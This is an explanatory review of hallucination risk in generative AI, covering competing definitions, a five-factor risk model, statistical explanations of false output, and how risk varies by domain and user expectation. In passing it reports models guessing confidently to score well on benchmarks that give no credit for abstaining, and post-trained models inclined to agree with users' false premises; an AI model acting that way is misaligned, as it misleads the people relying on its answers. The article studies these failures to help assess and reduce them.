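# Hallucination risk in generative AI applications: how it differs by domain and how to assess it

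## What a hallucination is, and why its rate is not its risk

A hallucination is false or unsupported content that a generative AI model presents as fact. Generative models learn from large collections of existing material and produce new text, images or sound; the most familiar are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers that Haruki Murakami won for his novels of alienation and surrealism. Murakami does write such novels, but Jon Fosse won the prize. The true claim and the false one appear in the same fluent sentence, and a reader cannot tell from the wording which is which.

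*AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) found that hardly anyone outside computer science had defined the term "hallucination" before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Now schools, law firms, hospitals and newsrooms use generative AI, and the people responsible for each application have to find out how often it makes false statements and how much harm follows. The rate depends partly on what the assessor counts as a hallucination, while the harm depends on who uses the tool and what they do with its answers.

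A language model writes by repeatedly predicting, from the text so far, a likely next word or piece of a word and adding it. This process can produce both accurate and inaccurate statements, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many applications add retrieval, in which software fetches documents from the web or a database for the model to use in its answer. Retrieval helps most when the answer is in a document, though Liu and colleagues note that a model can still misread a page or fail to reconcile two pages that disagree. A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Bang, Ji and colleagues observe in *HalluLens* (2025) that abstaining prevents the model from inventing an answer but does not add to its knowledge.

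### Factual errors and faithfulness errors

A factual error is a statement that contradicts known facts. A faithfulness error is a statement that the supplied source or retrieved document does not support, whether or not it is true.

If a museum leaflet says that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, and a chatbot's summary correctly adds that she won the Chemistry prize in 1911, the summary is factually accurate but contains a faithfulness error, because the leaflet never mentions the second prize. If the leaflet had misprinted 1903 as 1904 and the chatbot had copied the mistake, that date would be faithful to the leaflet but factually wrong. The true addition does no harm to a visitor who wants to learn about Curie. The same kind of error is serious for a clerk who uses the tool to summarise witness statements, because adding a detail the witness never gave misreports the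 evidence, even if the detail is true.

The older sense of "hallucination" concerns faithfulness to a source. Liu and colleagues trace it to research on machine translation, where the word meant output unrelated to the original sentence, and then to research on automatic summaries. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, researchers extended the term to almost anything false. The summarisation literature also distinguishes "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute (Curie's second prize, for instance). Not all papers use these labels the same way. Bang and colleagues, for example, use "extrinsic" for content inconsistent with the model's training data.

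Another example from Liu and colleagues shows how much the choice of standard matters. A user gives a model a passage which says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might call it correct.

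To fix this, they require evaluators to specify, before counting hallucinations, the reference that determines what is true, the part of that reference the model could see, and the rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. The evaluator then breaks an answer into checkable claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is marked false.

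This rule is strict in that a single false aside makes a long answer count as a hallucination. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a set of Arabic test questions, uses a separate label, "partial hallucination", for responses that deal with the main question and then add invented facts. The rule is also lenient, because a claim that the reference cannot settle is labelled "unknown" and not counted. The addition about Curie would therefore not count, unless the evaluator treated its absence from the leaflet as a contradiction. Under the broader definition, "false or unsupported", it counts. Liu and colleagues also concede that open-ended questions have no complete reference. In practice the evaluator has to use a limited reference from a particular date, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines, and the resulting rate measures disagreement with that reference.

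### What falls outside the term

Many failures are ordinary errors rather than hallucinations. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, is told to press "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If it reports that it is pressing Submit, it hallucinates, because no such button exists. If it reads the page correctly but presses Cancel, it makes a bad choice based on accurate information, which Liu and colleagues would class as a planning error.

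Other researchers define hallucination more broadly. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), includes cases where a user asks for a one-sentence summary and the model writes a paragraph. An overlong summary need not contain anything false, so counting it would inflate a rate meant to warn about misinformation. The survey also gives the example of a model that answers 50 for 5 + 5 × 5. This is a false statement presented as fact, which is the kind of hallucination that matters to a pupil using an AI mathematics tutor.

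Omissions can do as much damage as inventions, but some definitions of hallucination exclude them. A discharge summary that leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy may contain no false claim. In medical imaging, where software cleans up or reconstructs scans, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, recommend defining hallucinations narrowly as realistic-looking abnormalities that the software has made up. They call a real lesion that the software has erased an "illusion" and don't count it as a hallucination, although they consider such errors clinically significant. Other imaging studies count additions and removals together. Under the narrow definition, a product that tends to erase tumours could still have a low hallucination rate. Anyone assessing a tool that condenses or cleans up records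 therefore needs to count omissions separately.

An outdated answer is a factual error, but Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination if the model has reproduced its training data correctly. They imagine a model whose training data end in September 2023. When a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo, which was right when the training data ended but wrong after the Paris Games of 2024. By the same logic, if a user asks where a document says the latest Games were held, and the model answers "Paris" when the document names another city, that answer is a hallucination even though it is true.

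The distinction is useful to developers, who can fix outdated answers by supplying current documents and invented ones by having the model abstain. It is less useful to someone assessing a finished application, who usually cannot inspect the training data, and it doesn't help a person who has just read a wrong answer. It is sensible to count outdated answers as factual errors but label them separately.

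Deliberate fiction is not hallucination, because nobody presents it as fact. Alansari and Luqman distinguish the two by intention. Users ask for a poem or a story, but neither the user nor the designer wants a hallucination. According to Maleki and colleagues, computer vision researchers around 2000 used "hallucination" approvingly for software that filled in missing pixels in a blurred image with plausible ones.

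The last concept close to hallucination is expressed uncertainty. "I am not sure, but maybe Murakami" contains a wrong name but also a warning. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that the term should be reserved for confident errors, because a hedged answer gives the reader a reason to check. But of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors the team surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work had done so.

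### "Hallucination" or "confabulation"

Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases, collected 333 definitions of AI hallucination and found no agreed one. They also found objections to the word. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. The word also likens software errors to a symptom of mental illness, so Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) prefer "AI misinformation" in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*.

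The most successful alternative to "hallucination" is "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that a patient produces without intending to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that the term fits a system that makes things up from learned patterns, and that it does not imply consciousness. They admit that fewer people understand it. NIST has adopted the term. The stigma objection still applies, however, because confabulation is a symptom of dementia and brain injury.

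de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, would keep both words: confabulation for language models, and hallucination for speech-recognition software that transcribes words nobody spoke.

When counting errors, the choice of term matters less than which errors it covers, and the scope of "confabulation" is no more settled than that of "hallucination". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) applies "confabulation" only to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that varies the model's choice of words. In its example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes the wrong one. Kim and colleagues, whose paper shares an author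 with that one (Yarin Gal of Oxford), use the same word for nearly the opposite, a confident error that persists under every rewording and setting they try. They would call the wrong answer about sotorasib a "semantic illusion", because the model can also produce the right one.

| Source | Term | What counts | What stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Confabulation | Confident false content, departures from the prompt or input, self-contradiction | Errors that the system hedges |
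| Farquhar and colleagues | Confabulation | Wrong answers that vary arbitrarily | Consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned in training |
| Kim and colleagues | Confabulation | Confident errors that no rewording or setting corrects | Errors that some rewording corrects; hedged answers |
| de Boer and colleagues | Confabulation | Inventions that fill a gap in information | Errors copied from false training data |
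| Bang and colleagues | Hallucination | Content inconsistent with the training data or the input | Outdated answers that match the training data |
| Xia and colleagues | Hallucination | Invented abnormalities in a scan | Erased lesions |

Definitions differ on whether a popular myth that a chatbot repeats every time is a confabulation. NIST counts it as one, Kim and colleagues do if no rewording corrects it, and Farquhar and colleagues and de Boer and colleagues do not. A pupil who learns the myth from a tutoring tool is misinformed under any of these definitions, so an assessor who borrows a rate from a paper or a vendor should ask what was counted as an error. "Hallucination" remains the more common word, and its broad sense is useful in practice because it leaves out fewer false statements.

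### The five factors of risk

NIST defines risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences are. An error rate supplies only part of the likelihood. Between a false sentence on a screen and any harm, someone has to believe the sentence and then act on it or pass it on. Spelled out, the chain has five factors:

- How often people use the tool for the task. A rare error in a tool that a whole school system consults every day can reach more people than a common error in one that few people open.
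- How often the tool is wrong on that task. This is the hallucination rate, and it is the only factor that a test of the model alone can measure.
- How often the error goes unnoticed. Much depends on what users know and expect, and on whether anyone reviews the answer. Invented citations or a tidy but false chain of reasoning can make an error harder to spot.
- How often someone acts on the error, whether by repeating it, deciding something on the strength of it or simply learning it.
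- How severe the result is when they do.

The factors are not independent. NIST warns that people may rely too heavily on generative tools as the tools become more reliable, so the share of errors that nobody catches can rise as the error rate falls. Assessors can put numbers on the factors and combine them, but even without numbers, the factors explain why the same output can be harmless in one setting and serious in another.

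One example of invented history is the claim that in 1847, after a fire on a coal barge, Parliament passed a Canal Lamps Act that required every barge to carry a light after dark.

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for period detail and puts the invented Act it supplies into a story set on the canals. The Act is a hallucination if the novelist asked for a real law, but not if the request was for an invented one. The risk hardly changes between the two cases, because readers do not consult novels for statutes and few would act on the detail. The worst likely outcome is that a canal historian writes to point out the error.

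The same Act appears in revision notes that a tutoring tool writes for a pupil, listed between the Factory Act of 1833 and the Ten Hours Act of 1847. The pupil is still learning the subject, so she is badly placed to notice the error. Because she is revising, she memorises the Act and writes it in the exam. She may lose a mark, or believe for years that the Act was real. The harm to one pupil is small, but the tool may give similar notes to a great many pupils, and unless a teacher reads them, nobody checks them before the exam.

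In the third case, a lawyer represents a man hurt in a night-time collision between two barges. The court filing traces the duty to show a light to an Act of 1847, which the model invented. The lawyer rarely uses the model, perhaps for one query in one case. The error is also easier to catch than the one in the pupil's notes, because anyone can look up a statute and the other side has every reason to. But by the time the other side does, the lawyer has already relied on the Act in the filing. The client's argument then loses its legal basis, and the lawyer has to explain the citation to the judge. If nobody looks it up, the court may decide the man's claim on a law that never existed. If the lawyer had checked the statute before filing, the model would still have made the error, but it would not have harmed the client.

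## Why models state false things, and why some subjects suffer more

A model can invent an Act of Parliament while working just as its developers trained it to. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons, one for each stage of training. In pretraining, developers fit a "base model" to a huge body of text, and some false output follows from the statistics of that task even if every sentence in the text is true. In post-training, they adjust the base model, often to make it more truthful, but they judge progress by tests that give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know". The team, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

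### Producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one

A model can state false things even if all its training text is true. It would never err if it answered "I don't know" to everything or only copied sentences from that text, but pretraining does not aim for either behavior. It aims for a model that gives every possible text, including text the model has never seen, roughly the probability with which people actually write it.

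Kalai and colleagues compare this task with a simpler one, a quiz with the single question "Is this statement valid?" Half the quiz consists of valid statements, drawn as they occur in real text. The other half consists of plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take the quiz, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are E plausible errors, the rule is to call a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The model's rate of false output then obeys

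error rate ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares the model with real text: it is the gap between them in the total probability of all statements above the cut-off.

The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the quiz. The first is to accept a false statement as valid. That statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the quiz, but the model produces it with a probability of more than 1/E, so the mistake counts at least twice as much in the output as in the quiz. The second is to reject a true statement, which means the model gives too little probability to something people do write. When δ is small, the model puts about as much probability below the cut-off as real text does. The true statements below the cut-off can have a total probability of at most V/E, so the rest goes to false statements.

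Both subtracted terms tend to be small for the facts at issue. One is small because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so errors far outnumber valid answers even if "I don't know" also counts as valid. The other, δ, measures a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a "30% chance of rain". If a base model gave too much probability to everything above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training rewards such improvements.

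The inequality means that whatever makes true and false statements hard to tell apart also makes a base model write falsehoods. Spelling follows patterns that models learn well, so they rarely misspell. Other tasks also follow a pattern, but a particular model may represent it badly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. This is probably because it receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

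Other facts have no pattern. OpenAI's plain-language summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with pet photographs. Software can learn to sort millions of pictures into cats and dogs, but no algorithm could learn to sort them by the pet's birthday.

### Facts that appear only once

The team estimates roughly how often a base model will be wrong about facts that follow no pattern, using Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher logs 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the log, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once estimates how often the model will face a fact it has never seen.

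Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them (20%) concern someone whose birthday appears only once. A new birthday question, drawn from the same mix of people, then has about a 20% chance of concerning someone whose birthday is missing from the data. The model has learned nothing that bears on that person's birthday, so the proofs that accompany *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) treat telling true dates from false ones as a coin flip. The model's error rate on a true-or-false quiz is therefore at least half of 20%, or 10%, and doubling that gives a false output rate of at least 20%.

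The exact theorem gives a minimum error rate somewhat below 20%. It subtracts about half a percentage point because each question has two valid answers (the date and "I don't know") against 364 wrong ones. It also subtracts an allowance for chance in the sample, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N statements, which is about 1.5 points when N is 100 million. That leaves a minimum of about 18%, less any miscalibration, with 99% probability. With only a million statements, the allowance rises to nearly 12 points and the minimum falls below 8%, so the simple version ("20% appear once, therefore at least 20% errors") holds only for very large collections.

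A calibrated model can come close to this minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen and, for everyone else, spreads its guesses evenly over the year. In the birthday example, it would be wrong at most about 20.1% of the time.

The people mentioned once matter because a data set with many of them has probably missed many others entirely, and the model makes up birthdays for those missing people. The result doesn't imply that models get the once-mentioned people wrong, since an ideal learner remembers them perfectly. Where nothing appears only once, the theorem gives no minimum error rate. For example, training text repeats the capitals of countries many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between facts seen once,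 calibration and hallucination.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about the birthdays missing from its training data, but it often fails to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

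Their explanation is that developers choose between models by their scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks mark answers only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, so a model that always guesses will beat an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks the team examined gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model scores replies to real users out of 10. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while an otherwise fair answer containing hallucinations could get 5 or 6.

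Ranking models by accuracy alone can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and hardly ever abstained. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy even though it was wrong more than three times as often.

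The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer cost L points. A model that has a probability c of being right can expect to score

c − (1 − c)L

if it answers. This is more than zero only when c is greater than L/(1 + L). Call that threshold t. Solving t = L/(1 + L) for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t), so a test designer who wants answers only above confidence t should deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong one.

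| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, an error that the *Nature* version corrects. With a penalty of 1, o4-mini would score about −56 points per hundred questions on the SimpleQA figures above and GPT-5-mini about −5, which reverses their order. Both would have scored higher by answering nothing. The right threshold depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues remark that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift.

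In February 2026 they also tried the stated penalties on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this precaution reduced errors but also reduced accuracy (Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the penalty, the precaution raised every model's score at every penalty above zero. When the penalty was zero, the models were told to always answer, so they chose the better of their two answers, which also helped. Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

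This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage caution, but weaker evidence that they are why hallucination persists, because the team did not retrain any model under the new scoring. The team also concedes that real users seldom state how confident they want an answer to be. Some newer tests, including AA-Omniscience, count wrong answers and abstentions separately.

### What the bounds leave open

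Kalai and Vempala (2024) introduced the facts-seen-once argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They proved that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least close to the share of facts that appear once in its training data, minus a term for miscalibration and some small corrections. Their example was a social media post about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. If about half of such posts record something mentioned nowhere else, about half of the similar posts a calibrated model writes will be made up. That paper dealt with models that produce text unprompted. The 2025 paper extended the analysis to models that answer questions and can abstain.

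The "must" in the 2024 paper's title applies only to calibrated models, and Kalai and Vempala caution against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training, as one would expect if post-training sacrifices some calibration to reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to inevitability. A system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered only what those cover and said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be of limited use as a chatbot, and three papers from 2026 examine the drawbacks of this kind of restraint.

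Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. In the 2024 framework, any model that produces statements outside its training data will, with high probability, produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data does not fix this by itself. However, the framework makes restrictive assumptions. It treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, so a model cannot use a rule to infer new facts, and it defines truth only by whether the source of the training text could have contained the statement. Their experiment was also small. It used very simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and judges decided whether the output could pass as a review. They suggest that feedback on a model's answers might reduce hallucination even while the model continues to produce new statements.

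In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) study how limited memory can cause hallucination. They assume ideal conditions, in which the data are perfect and include every true fact, and the model may abstain. The model only has to distinguish the facts it has seen from a vastly larger number of plausible non-facts. If it has too little memory to store the facts exactly, the most efficient strategy is to assign high confidence to every fact and the same high confidence to a fraction of the non-facts. Their theorem shows that a model that accepts all facts and a share ε of non-facts needs about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. Accepting one non-fact in a thousand takes about 10 bits per fact, each further halving of that share takes one more bit, and no finite amount of memory brings it to zero. Small models trained on random strings, and larger ones fine-tuned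 on book numbers (ISBNs), showed the predicted pattern.

The facts-seen-once argument doesn't explain why models invent references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Publications usually appear many times in training data, on personal web pages, in catalogues and in other papers' reference lists. Limited memory is a plausible cause, as Kalai and Vempala had already suggested. A model can always stop hallucinating by refusing more often, but Guo and Li show that a model with fixed memory will then also refuse to answer, or forget, things it was taught.

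*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) proves a similar trade-off for formal logic. For a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, no computer program can answer yes to every statement the theory proves and no to every statement it refutes, even if it may abstain on the rest. This worst-case result does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition only, and Imamura says that it does not estimate any real error rate. The even more abstract *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that some collections of formal languages can be generated at a given error rate but no lower.

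A school or law firm cannot use this theory to estimate how often its own tool will be wrong. A bound on base models does not carry over to a product whose developer has post-trained the model, connected it to a search engine and instructed it when to decline. The theory is more useful for identifying which questions are likely to produce false answers.

### What raises the error rate in a subject

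The most direct prediction is that models will make more errors on details that few sources record and no rule determines. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts such details with inequalities such as 2.345754 < 8.754, which a model can get right without having seen them because they follow from the structure of numbers. Applications at risk include tools for family and local history, biographies of people who are not famous, background checks on small firms, and searches for minor court decisions. Reliability can also vary within a subject. A history tutor may be reliable on the Factory Act of 1833, which textbooks commonly cover, but unreliable on the by-laws of one mill town. An average score for history would hide this difference, so test questions need to match what users ask.

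**Rules that change with time or place.** The theorems assume that facts don't change, but rules do, and training data stop at a cutoff date. A tax allowance that stood for ten years may appear on thousands of pages and the new figure on a handful or none, so the model is more likely to give the old figure. Teaching it to abstain on rare facts would not help much, because the outdated figure is common in its training data.

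Differences between jurisdictions cause errors when a question doesn't say which jurisdiction applies. A person can make a will at 18 in England and at 12 in Scotland. If a user asks for the minimum age without naming a country, either number may be wrong for that user, and nothing in the exchange shows which. Kalai and colleagues call this missing information "latent context" and leave it outside their theory. Their example is a question about phones that the model takes to mean mobile phones when the user meant landlines. Tools for tax, benefits, tenancy, immigration, voting procedures and clinical guidelines are exposed to this problem because the rules vary by place and users often don't know that, so they don't think to say where they live.

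A prompt can contain a false premise. Kalai and Vempala give the example "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named…", which no true list can complete, but a model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to supply names. Post-training can make this worse. It often relies on people's ratings of answers, and *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* warns that this makes models inclined to agree with the user. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* treats misleading prompts as a source of hallucination separate from the model's own defects.

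Tutoring tools are especially likely to get questions based on mistakes, since pupils ask about things they don't fully understand. A pupil whose revision notes mention a nonexistent Canal Lamps Act of 1847 may ask why Parliament passed it, and an answer about the dangers of unlit barges would confirm her mistake. The same risk arises when a patient asks what dose of an unsuitable drug to take, or a lawyer asks for more cases like one that doesn't exist. A test whose questions all rest on correct assumptions will miss these failures.

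Longer answers are more likely to contain a falsehood because each additional claim could be wrong. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with n claims contains at least one falsehood with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for ten claims and 45% for thirty. In practice errors tend to cluster, because a model that has mixed up two people will get several details wrong at once. Fewer answers then contain an error, but those that do contain more of them. Kalai and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, count any response containing a falsehood as an error, though they add that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for something like a biography.

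Lesson plans, revision notes, research reports, patient summaries and news digests all have this risk. A tool that looks reliable when it answers one-line questions can still make a mistake in nearly half of the handouts it writes, if each contains thirty claims. How much that matters depends on whether the reader relies on every line or only on the gist.

**Retrieval errors.** Fetching documents addresses several of these problems. It can supply rare facts and current rules, and Guo and Li describe it as outside memory that saves the model from having to store every fact in its parameters. Kalai and Vempala add that there is no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, since software can compare the answer with the text and discard whatever does not match. But the answer can still be wrong if the software fetches the wrong passage or the model misreads the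 right one.

If a Scottish user asks how old someone must be to make a will and the search returns an English page, the model may report the page accurately and still give the wrong age. The answer is faithful to its source but factually wrong, so checking it against that source would not catch the error. If the search returns the Scottish page but the model takes a figure from the wrong paragraph, the answer is unfaithful, and the same check could catch it. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a model for guessing when the search finds nothing useful, and that search does not help with errors such as miscounted letters.

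Applications that search large collections of similar-looking documents are the most exposed. Examples are legal research tools, company help desks with several versions of the same policy, and assistants that look up clinical guidelines. Their answers usually come with a link, which makes checking easier but may also lead users to assume that somebody has already checked. An assessor should save the retrieved passages with each answer, because otherwise it is impossible to tell whether the search failed or the model misread the passages, and the two problems need different fixes.

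## What users of the application expect to be true

An assessment starts with a written description of who uses the application, for what task, and which parts of its output they will take as fact. Without that description, an assessor cannot tell which false statements to count. Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026) write in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, "It is all about expectations."

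The description should go part by part, because few tools produce only fact or only fiction.

| Use | What users take as fact | What they accept as invented |
|---|---|---|
| Storytelling | Little, apart from what the story says about real people and places | Plot, characters, dialogue |
| Brainstorming | Claims attached to an idea, such as "a raffle needs no licence" | The ideas themselves |
| Search | Every statement, and the existence and content of every linked page | Nothing |
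| Tutoring | Explanations, worked steps, the verdict on the pupil's own answer | The people and apples in practice problems |
| Professional advice | Every statement and citation, and the absence of any serious omission | Openly hypothetical examples |
| Historical novel | Period detail that the writer wants to be real | Plot and private lives |
| Role-play history lesson | Dates, laws, wages and customs that come up in conversation | The character's name, family and feelings |

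Applications need the most care when users expect only some of the output to be true. In a role-play lesson, for example, a pupil might interview a chatbot that plays a mill worker of the 1840s. She knows the worker is invented, so it does her no harm if his daughters are too. But she will copy his working hours into her notes, and the chatbot presents them in the same way as the details about his family. An assessor of this tool should check the hours, wages and laws it describes, but doesn't need to check the family details. A historical novelist is better placed than the pupil because she knows which details she needs to be real and can say so in her request.

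Hallucination risk depends as much on who the users are as on the task. Shoufan and Esmaeil surveyed 63 final-year computer engineering students for *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), and many of them thought of the model as a search engine that looks things up in a database and makes something up only when the lookup fails. Someone who believes this will take any specific-looking answer for a stored fact.

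Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, asked 1,000 American adults who use chatbots at least monthly how important it would be to know when the chatbot is not confident. The share who called it important was 79% for health, 77% for legal matters, 72% for financial planning and 59% for everyday needs such as recipes. It was lowest for role-play, entertainment and games, but at 42% it is still high enough that an assessor can't assume users of an entertainment product expect nothing in it to be true.

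### Invention as a feature

Fingscheidt and colleagues, engineers at TU Braunschweig, argue that generative AI works satisfactorily only if its developers allow it some "fantasy". Their case rests on how software picks each next piece of text. The model gives every candidate i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly the software favors likelier words. If two candidate words have scores of 2 and 0, the likelier one has a probability of 98% at T = 0.5, 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. The software usually discards the least likely candidates and picks at random from the rest. Always taking the top candidate would minimize the chance of a wrong next word, but it can ruin the result. The team built a video generator that continues a street scene from two frames. When it always took the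 top candidate, the picture froze after one second. With 50 candidates to pick from, a crossing car turned left and disappeared, and with 500, a pedestrian led a horse into the junction and mounted it.

An engineer who wants unusual scenes for testing a self-driving car would welcome the horse, but someone who asks a factual question expects a correct answer. Fingscheidt and colleagues asked a small Llama 3 model which river flows through Braunschweig (it is the Oker). With no minimum probability for candidate tokens, the model answered "Ocker", which is not a river. With a minimum of 6% it named the Oste, and with 15% the Oder, adding in the same sentence that the Oder does not flow through Braunschweig. They regard that last answer as a step towards truthfulness, but one question to one small model is weak evidence for this. Raising the minimum made the output less random but never produced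 the right river, so an assessor should not assume that a "low creativity" setting makes a reference tool safe.

Recent evidence suggests that a storytelling tool need not tolerate false details to produce good stories. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 79 models the same 80 tasks and scored every response both for novelty that the prompt allows and for content that the prompt does not support. One task was to write a story that stays within a sheet of facts, which is close to what a historical novelist wants. Models that told better stories on this task tended to add fewer unsupported details, with a rank correlation of −0.66, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfectly opposite ranking. The study also compared seven types of imagination with nine types of hallucination under three ways of scoring. Only 23 of the 189 resulting correlations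 passed all the statistical checks, and 22 of those were negative.

Tang and colleagues conclude that imagination is an "antidote" to hallucination, a stronger claim than their data support. The correlation between the overall imagination and hallucination scores was −0.41, but it shrank to −0.09 once they adjusted for the models' general capability, and it was only −0.14 when human raters scored the outputs. Perhaps more capable models are both more imaginative and less prone to hallucinate. The study does weaken the claim that good stories need false facts, so the developer of a historical fiction tool can't excuse wrong dates by saying the tool would be dull without them.

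### Whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones

Lawyers have argued the opposite, that the way an answer is delivered implies it is accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) argues that fluent, confident text encourages users to trust it, whatever the designers intended. The paper's "accuracy paradox" includes NIST's concern that people rely too heavily on tools as the tools become more reliable. These are arguments rather than measurements, but several experiments are relevant to whether fluent, confident text encourages trust.

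The best-known study is *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 122 Americans 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated how likely the answers were to be right.

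The team also measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. They used a statistic called AUC, which here is how often a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.50. People scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the software contained information about which answers were doubtful that did not reach the reader.

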